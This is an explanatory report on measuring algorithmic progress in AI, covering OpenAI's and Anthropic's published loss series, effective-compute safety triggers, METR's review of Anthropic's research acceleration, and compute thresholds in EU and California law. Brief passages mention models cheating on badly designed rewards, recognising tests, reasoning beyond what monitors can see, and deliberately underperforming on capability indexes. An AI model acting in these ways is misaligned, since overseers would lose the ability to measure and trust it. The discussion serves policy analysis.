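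Which version uses less compute overall depends on how many problems it has to solve. Training took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP for the larger version and 6 × 10²⁰ for the smaller one. If each attempt is 300 tokens long, the smaller version needs an extra 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per problem, so its total compute would match the larger version's after about 390,000 problems. A company with millions of users would pass that number quickly, but someone with a single dangerous problem to solve would stay far below it.

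A fair comparison of two methods has to fix the performance and the computation per answer together. If C(P, a) is the least training compute with which a method reaches performance P while spending at most a FLOP on each answer, the gain is

$$\text{gain}(P, a) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(P, a)}{C_{\text{new}}(P, a)}$$

Researchers could calculate this by testing each model at several inference compute budgets. The older model must also be able to use the full budget, for example by voting over many answers, or the comparison will favour the model trained to think for longer.

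Prices and token counts are poor substitutes for FLOP in this comparison. In MIRI's pair of Alibaba models, the newer one generated seven times as many tokens and cost about eleven times as much to run. But it uses about 3 billion parameters per token, against 72 billion for the older one. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, its output took about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, against 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for the older model. Attention over long chains of reasoning would narrow the gap, but on this rough count the newer model didn't need more compute per answer to make up for its lower training compute.

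Reinforcement learning can move computation the other way, from answering to training. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that it steadily raised the share of puzzles a model solved on the first attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. Much of the training therefore taught these models to solve on the first attempt puzzles they could already solve with repeated attempts. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that the models had almost never played before.

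### Disagreement over what counts as algorithmic progress

Epoch AI counts the first reasoning models as software progress, like the switch from LSTMs to transformers. MIRI's estimate defends including them with the same comparison, since nobody studying earlier years would exclude the later models because more of them were transformers. But it acknowledges that reasoning may be different, because a model that uses more compute on each answer may be substituting it for training compute, which could make a comparison with older models improper.

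Ord's analysis makes that concern more serious. He expects most future gains from this kind of training to require ever longer reasoning, which would make every use more expensive. On that view, much of the apparent efficiency gain comes from shifting costs from the developer's training budget to users' bills.

All of these gains count as algorithmic progress if the term means any fall in the training compute needed for a given performance. But letting an unchanged model think for longer would then count too. Holding computation per answer fixed avoids this, and would reduce the gain from reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about 10 to 3 or less. The larger figure is more relevant, however, for judging what someone could do with a model trained below a legal threshold, because they could pay for longer answers.

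## Figures from inside AI companies

AI companies know the loss and training compute of every model they train, including models they never release, while outside researchers have to estimate these figures. The leading American companies have published very few of them in recent years, although two of the companies used such figures in their safety policies in 2023.

### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

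Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company tests and protects its models. The first version, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities every time effective compute grew fourfold, even partway through a training run. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have taken without improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning, and planned to estimate it from measures such as the loss on a test set. It also aimed to set each test's alarm level about a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Because that margin is larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model that stayed just below the alarm level in one test should still be safe at the next.

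The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

Better methods and more compute both count towards such a trigger. If compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and Anthropic's tests, which are due at each fourfold increase, come about every six months. If methods improve 10-fold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the tests would be slightly more than four months apart. Using the exponent relating loss to compute that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, 0.050, each fourfold increase lowers the loss by about 7%.

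Outsiders could not check whether a company had reached a trigger, because the companies kept the necessary losses, compute figures and scaling laws secret. In June 2024, for example, Anthropic stated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than its previous best model, Claude 3 Opus, but had not reached the fourfold mark. It gave no figures, so outsiders could not tell how close the model had come.

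The 2023 policy also required tests every three months to catch gains from post-training, which loss mostly doesn't reflect. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but applied it to areas relevant to serious risks. It also added a second trigger of six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.

That version also used effective compute to set a threshold for one dangerous ability. An AI would reach it if it could speed up AI research so much that effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put the average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold in a year. If compute itself grew about fivefold a year, Anthropic's average implies that methods improved around sevenfold a year, more than twice the rate from the 2024 statistical fit.

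Both companies have since moved towards judging models by what they can do. OpenAI's April 2025 revision sets its levels by ability, and the highest level for AI research applies to a model that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic now relies on regular risk reports, which outsiders sometimes review. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, which covers the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

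### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out text from its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve the open mathematics problems OpenAI had been posing to its models for over a year.

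If these losses use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and the newer model 47%. Losses on code are far lower than the speedrun's 3.28 on web pages because code is much more predictable.

Pachocki argues that loss will remain informative after today's benchmarks have become too easy. He credits falling loss with abilities that nobody had specifically trained for, such as GPT-3's ability to learn from a few examples in its input and GPT-4's ability to make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. He expects further large changes at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

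He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The developers would then agree on the next limit. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

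Pachocki concedes four weaknesses:

- Companies train on different data and test on different text, so their losses aren't directly comparable.
- Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out progress made after pretraining, above all in reasoning.
- Nobody knows the floor. As models approach it, loss will fall more slowly even if each small fall brings a larger gain in ability.

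The second weakness makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* uses five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to study why test scores are much harder to predict than pretraining performance. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

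He chose loss on code as his measure because OpenAI relies on it most today. He notes that it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what OpenAI trained them on. A company that raised the share of code in its training data would also lower its models' loss on code without necessarily improving them at anything else.

### A sudden acceleration

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss series, which covers 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased model from November with a loss of 0.732. If the faster rate continued from that model, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

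Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they are almost three years apart. By this measure, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The losses are also relevant to SemiAnalysis' claim that OpenAI built several generations of reasoning models on GPT-4o. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, as one would expect if they share a base model. o3 has a loss of 0.902, which could mean its base is slightly different.

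A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the series. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokeniser, while GPT-4o used o200k, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary and can cover the same text with fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The switch could therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It can't explain the acceleration in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

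Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. Small size alone is unlikely to have caused such a steady fall, because every model was tested on the same text and much of the random error would cancel out. A change in the training data is a more plausible cause. Even if OpenAI kept the test files out of training, later models may have learned from similar code in the same projects.

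Microsoft has shown that two companies can compare losses directly if they cooperate. OpenAI gave it access to the test text, and Microsoft already used the same tokeniser. Its model MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenisers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{T}{B}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

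Here L is the loss per token, T is the number of tokens and B is the number of bytes in the text. The formula divides the total loss by the number of bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser, so models that split text into different tokens can be compared. Companies would still need test text that all of them could use and none had trained on.

### Anthropic's loss data and its reply

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who was first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper. Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

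The largest is that reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. To show this he sets each model's loss beside its score on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, gives the values:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI's test text* | | |
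| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| *Anthropic's test text* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

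The three Sonnet models have practically the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points more than the first. A limit on loss could block the weaker of two models and allow the stronger. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which scores 12 points higher.

Among the newest models, a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in AECI either. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 4.7 points. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, loss fell three times as much, but AECI rose by only 2 points. METR found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's data, where improvement in loss has accelerated since early 2026 but ECI scores have not accelerated as much.

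Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the values in the two loss columns. The shapes are fairly similar. Anthropic's loss fell slowly from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and reached 0.225 in November 2026.

AECI scores also need to be interpreted with care. Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, which favours Claude. Anthropic also hasn't clearly explained how its index differs from Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more programming tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own over many steps. These problems don't weaken the comparison between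 the three Sonnet models much, because Anthropic trained and tested all of them.

### How a developer could game a loss limit

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. Researchers normally worry that developers will make their results look better, but a limit reverses the incentive, because a model with a higher measured loss can be trained further before reaching it.

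机器之心 lists several ways to do this. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, when loss often drops quickly, and recover the lost performance later. It could add other training goals, or switch to text diffusion, which produces text by repeatedly refining a rough version and doesn't train on the usual loss. It could also let the format of its training data drift from that of the test text. None of these steps has to make the model worse after reinforcement learning.

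A worse pretraining loss does a developer almost no commercial harm, since customers don't choose products by it. To lower its score on a capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, and auditors could detect misreporting fairly easily. This argument is strong for products on sale but weaker for internal models that no customer uses. A company could also have a model underperform on the index's tests while still using it for research.

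The third objection is about safety. If developers could not improve pretraining, Kaplan expects them to put far more reinforcement learning into smaller base models, or even to move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage. He thinks this would be more dangerous, because one badly designed reward among thousands of training tasks can teach a model to cheat to get high scores. As evidence, he cites automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. Four models that went through post-training together scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest base model to the largest.

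He calls this evidence preliminary. The largest model, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. Stronger base models also pose a risk because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan thinks developers can limit this risk by also strengthening the models that monitor them.

He would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures:

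- a capability index for finished models;
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that research still involves people.

Independent evaluators inside each company would test unreleased models, and developers would wait some days before using a new model for research on AI capabilities. Pachocki's proposal also allows for measurements other than loss, so the two disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss.

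Kaplan's list would cover reinforcement learning, but a company can calculate a capability index only after post-training. Outsiders would also struggle to reproduce AECI while Anthropic keeps its details private.

### Why loss needs training compute beside it

Neither company's curve measures algorithmic progress, because better methods and more compute both lower loss. Pachocki attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, but does not say how much each contributed.

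A graph of loss against time can also be flat while training methods improve. If GPT-4o reached GPT-4's loss with half the compute, OpenAI's methods became twice as efficient, but the graph would show no progress. Companies often use better methods to make models cheaper instead of stronger, so gains that don't appear on such a graph may be common.

Going from a fall in loss to a growth in effective compute takes a scaling law. With the usual form, a fall from L₁ to L₂ multiplies effective compute by

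$$\left(\frac{L_1 - L_{\infty}}{L_2 - L_{\infty}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

OpenAI has published neither the exponent α nor the floor L∞ for its code. Suppose α is 0.1 and training compute grew fivefold between GPT-4, at 0.91, and the model at 0.76. The result then depends almost entirely on the floor:

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute | Gain from methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 times | 1.2 times |
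| 0.3 | 17 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.6 | about 750 times | about 150 times |

All three floors are consistent with the published losses.

The same formula gives a partial check on Anthropic's 2024 statement about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The loss fell from 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050 and no floor, the estimated growth in effective compute is about threefold, below the fourfold trigger. A floor of 0.1 raises the estimate to about 5.5-fold, which would have required the full set of tests. The statement may well have been correct, since Anthropic knew its own scaling law, but the newly published losses aren't enough to confirm it.

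To make the calculation possible, a company would have to publish each model's training compute and loss. It would also need to train a few small models by an older method and test them on the same text, so that others could fit the reference curve. Anthropic has said only that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Companies have a reason to withhold the rest, because publishing it would show competitors how good their methods are. An independent evaluator could check the figures privately and publish only the resulting gain.

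### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has studied a related question inside Anthropic. It asked how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and published its answer on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

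The central measurement is the growth of AECI. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This would mean that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR's overall judgement is also that progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

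Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and is 1.4 when the analysis includes models from every developer. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low.

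In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that the public models alone fit a simpler account, in which there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and the rate otherwise stayed the same. The newer, unreleased models make that account hard to maintain, and raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October 2026.

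METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the review's most important result on algorithmic progress, because outside researchers have rarely been able to rule compute out. Training compute could still have been growing, but not faster than before. The finding also doesn't rule out the use of extra compute for experiments and for producing training data.

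If compute kept growing at its old rate, progress in methods must have accelerated by more than the index did. In the *Rosetta Stone* figures, for example, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year before the acceleration, 0.30 from methods and 0.25 from compute. If Anthropic's progress had the same split and then became 1.9 times as fast, the total would be about 1.05 units a year. Subtracting the unchanged 0.25 for compute leaves 0.80 for methods, about 2.7 times their earlier contribution. The low and high ends of METR's interval give 1.9 and 4.3 times.

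With that paper's k of 0.168, an annual gain of 0.80 units would cut the training compute needed for a fixed capability more than a hundredfold each year. That figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate, because it relies on a different index and an average over several companies, and the exponential formula magnifies any error. The calculation also credits methods with every gain that didn't come from training compute, including gains from more reinforcement learning tasks, longer reasoning at answer time and any training aimed at the benchmarks. METR published how fast scores rose, but not how much less compute Anthropic now needs to reach a given score.

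METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors influenced its start in late 2025. Employees' own reports are a weak guide to AI's effect on the pace of progress. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the models improved only about twice as fast. Some of the gap may come from exaggeration, and some from real work that did little to improve the models or had to wait for experiments to finish.

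The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because of Anthropic's policy. The current version still includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, based on her reading of the policy and her METR colleagues' report. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. These differences are well within the uncertainty, so whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of exactly 2 depends largely on who interprets the data.

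Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but let METR publish its main conclusions about risk. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes its absence more serious. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. The public therefore has an estimate of the total acceleration, but not the evidence needed to divide it between pretraining, data and reinforcement learning.

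## Compute thresholds in law and how they are revised

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which AI developers have special duties. They count raw FLOP without adjusting for the efficiency of a developer's methods, so a threshold that suits one year's models can become outdated as methods improve. Legislators can address this by letting someone revise the threshold, or by adding criteria that cover models below it.

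| Rule | Threshold | Other criteria | Fine-tuning | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission can designate models below the threshold | Counts | Counts |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Counts | Not mentioned |
| US executive order, 2023 (rescinded) | 10²⁶ operations | 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

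### What the laws count

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk" unless its developer can show that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data and benchmark results, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A very efficient model could therefore be designated without any change to the threshold.

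The Act's introductory notes list pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count towards the total. For Orca, the small model trained on GPT-4's answers, this would add the compute used to generate those answers, equal to roughly 6% of Orca's own training compute. The notes don't mention the far larger amount used to train GPT-4.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a provider, as a rule of thumb, if its changes use more than a third as much compute as the original training did. Cursor's Composer 2.5 would far exceed that threshold, since Cursor's further training took nearly six times as much compute as training the base model.

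California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

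SB 53 seems to limit these duties to people who have themselves used 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a start-up uses 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train. The result is a frontier model under the Act, but on the most natural reading the start-up isn't a frontier developer. If the Act had imposed duties on every company with a frontier model, it would have covered many more businesses.

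SB 53 also doesn't cover every dangerous event involving a model above its compute threshold. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the law did not cover the 2026 OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

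The 10²⁶ figure goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than that many operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order allowed the Department of Commerce to replace both thresholds and required it to update them regularly. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department had changed either threshold.

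*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, finds that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes an early version of New York's RAISE Act that was broader than SB 53. It used the same 10²⁶ threshold but also covered smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. The $5 million figure was for models distilled from a frontier model, which a threshold on the distilled model's own compute would miss. Reason Foundation also describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

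### Who can change the number

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Article 51 directs the Commission to do this when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It doesn't set a timetable or specify what evidence of efficiency the Commission must consider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines explained how to count compute but kept the threshold at 10²⁵.

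The two developments named in Article 51 may justify changing the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't make a model trained with that much compute any more capable, which could be a reason to raise it.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The California Governor's Office (2025) presents this yearly review as the way to keep the law responsive to new technology. But the department can only advise the Legislature, which must pass a bill to change any threshold.

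The department has to consider five things:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards, and it must align with a federal definition where that fits the Act's purposes;
- the views of industry, academics, open-source developers and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether outsiders can check who meets it.

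Algorithmic efficiency isn't on the list, so it can be considered only under a general instruction to assess recent evidence and reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. The last three items also favour a plain FLOP count over effective compute, because outsiders can't calculate a company's effective compute and the company itself can't be certain of it until after training.

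The review's stated aim matters even more than its evidence. The department must recommend changes that keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, following the frontier would raise the threshold from 10²⁶ to about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three years. If the aim were instead to keep covering models with the abilities that take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and algorithms improved threefold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period, about 3,400 times lower than if it followed the frontier.

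The legislature that passed SB 53 recognized that following the frontier would leave a gap. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that additional legislation may then be needed.

Earlier proposals would have given officials more power. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered, but legislators replaced this with the advisory report to address opponents' concerns. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set a compute threshold for fine-tuned models.

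The same concern has come up in Congress, where Representatives Trahan and Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn much of the Californian and New York framework into federal law. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes an early critic who accepted that the bill wouldn't end open-source AI but still called it awful, because the regulator could move the thresholds. This objection can be made to any mechanism fast enough to keep up with algorithmic progress, because lowering the threshold quickly can also bring new companies under the law quickly.

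Better evidence could make such decisions easier to defend. In November 2026, an expert panel appointed by Newsom recommended that California license independent auditors and require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Licensed auditors could in principle also check efficiency figures that companies won't publish.

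### How fast a fixed threshold loses its reach

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that legal definitions based on FLOP may not last, because new architectures keep making training more efficient. How long they last depends on the rate. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_1)}{\ln g}$$

The table applies this to an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, using rates from the estimates above.

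| Yearly fall in compute | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.9 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The last row is hard to believe. A single A100 could do 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations in under three weeks at top speed, so a rate of 60 times a year would soon let anyone with one good chip match today's frontier abilities. MIRI's rates come from models released over about two years and include distillation from stronger models, and they may not continue. They are more useful for judging what could happen in the next year than for setting a rule meant to last five years.

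Even the slower rates of algorithmic progress are fast compared with legislation. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, about 15 months before the first review is due. An ability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the signing would need about 2.5 × 10²⁵ by then if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ at 6 times and 3 × 10²⁴ at 16 times.

If legislators want a threshold to keep working until the next revision, they have to set it below the compute that a dangerous ability needs today. With a year between reviews and another year to pass a bill, the margin has to be g², where g is the factor by which algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed each year. The margin is 9 if g is 3, 36 if g is 6, and 256 if g is 16. A Commission that could act within months would need a much smaller margin.

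Thresholds in dollars stop covering models of a given ability sooner than thresholds in FLOP do, because hardware also gets cheaper. If the hardware performance a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about 4.5-fold a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost $10 million in about a year and a half, while the compute needed to train it would take more than two years to fall tenfold. Adjusting the threshold for inflation, as SB 1047 would have done, slightly speeds up this loss of coverage because it raises the dollar figure.

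### Lowering the threshold with an efficiency index

A legislature could instead write the adjustment into the law. A regulator would publish an efficiency index I(t), the estimated compute-equivalent gain since the law took effect, and the threshold would be

$$T(t) = \frac{T_0}{I(t)}$$

If the threshold started at 10²⁶ FLOP and the index reached 3 after one year, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would have the difficult task of estimating the index, while developers would still only have to count their own FLOP. If the regulator announced the new threshold in advance, developers would know before training whether the law applied.

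That estimate could easily be wrong, and a mistake in the rate compounds. If the index grows at an assumed rate ĝ and the true rate is g, then after t years the ratio of the threshold to the compute a dangerous model really needs is (g/ĝ)ᵗ. Suppose the regulator assumes 3 times a year:

| True yearly rate | Error after one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.9 times too low | 6.6 times too low | 23 times too low |
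| 6 times | 2 times too high | 8 times too high | 32 times too high |
| 16 times | 5 times too high | 150 times too high | 4,300 times too high |

A threshold can miss dangerous models if it is too high, or impose duties on harmless ones if it is too low. A fixed threshold is equivalent to an index with a rate ĝ of 1. Any index with a rate between 1 and the true rate therefore removes part of a fixed threshold's error, even if that rate is much too cautious.

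Measuring the gain again each year would help, depending on how the regulator does it. If each year's estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in a random direction, multiplying four of them typically gives an error of a factor of about 2.3. If all four are wrong in the same direction, for example because of a weak baseline, the error is a factor of about 5. The regulator could avoid this compounding by comparing each new generation of methods directly with those of the starting year. But that comparison gets harder over time because nobody trains the old methods at the new scale, and the choice of reference can change the measured rate, as it did with the LSTM.

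The regulator would also have to decide whether the index should include distillation, and gains that appear only in training runs above the threshold.

The number of additional developers a falling threshold would cover depends on how many train at each scale. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and that each tenfold drop in compute multiplies the number by √10, or about 3.2. If the threshold were lowered in line with an index of algorithmic progress, after three years it would cover 26 developers if the index grew threefold a year, 73 if it grew sixfold and 320 if it grew 16-fold. A regulator who assumed sixfold growth when the true rate was threefold would burden 47 developers unnecessarily, while one who assumed threefold when it was sixfold would miss 47 developers able to train a dangerous model.

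This assumes developers' training compute stays constant. If every developer's compute also grew fivefold a year, even a fixed threshold would cover 56 developers after three years, and a threshold that fell by a factor of 3 each year would cover 290.

A revenue condition limits how many developers face a law's main duties. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added one to SB 53, originally at $100 million, to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. They later raised it to $500 million. But the condition works against the purpose of an efficiency index, which lowers the compute threshold because smaller developers can now build what only the largest could build before. The revenue condition then exempts many of those developers from the main duties.

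### Anthropic's proposal and the objection from David Sacks

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold together with financial conditions. Its Advanced AI Framework, written mainly for the US federal government, would cover a developer that meets both of these criteria:

- it develops models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

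The $500 million would rise with inflation. Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

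The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimates that the criteria would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

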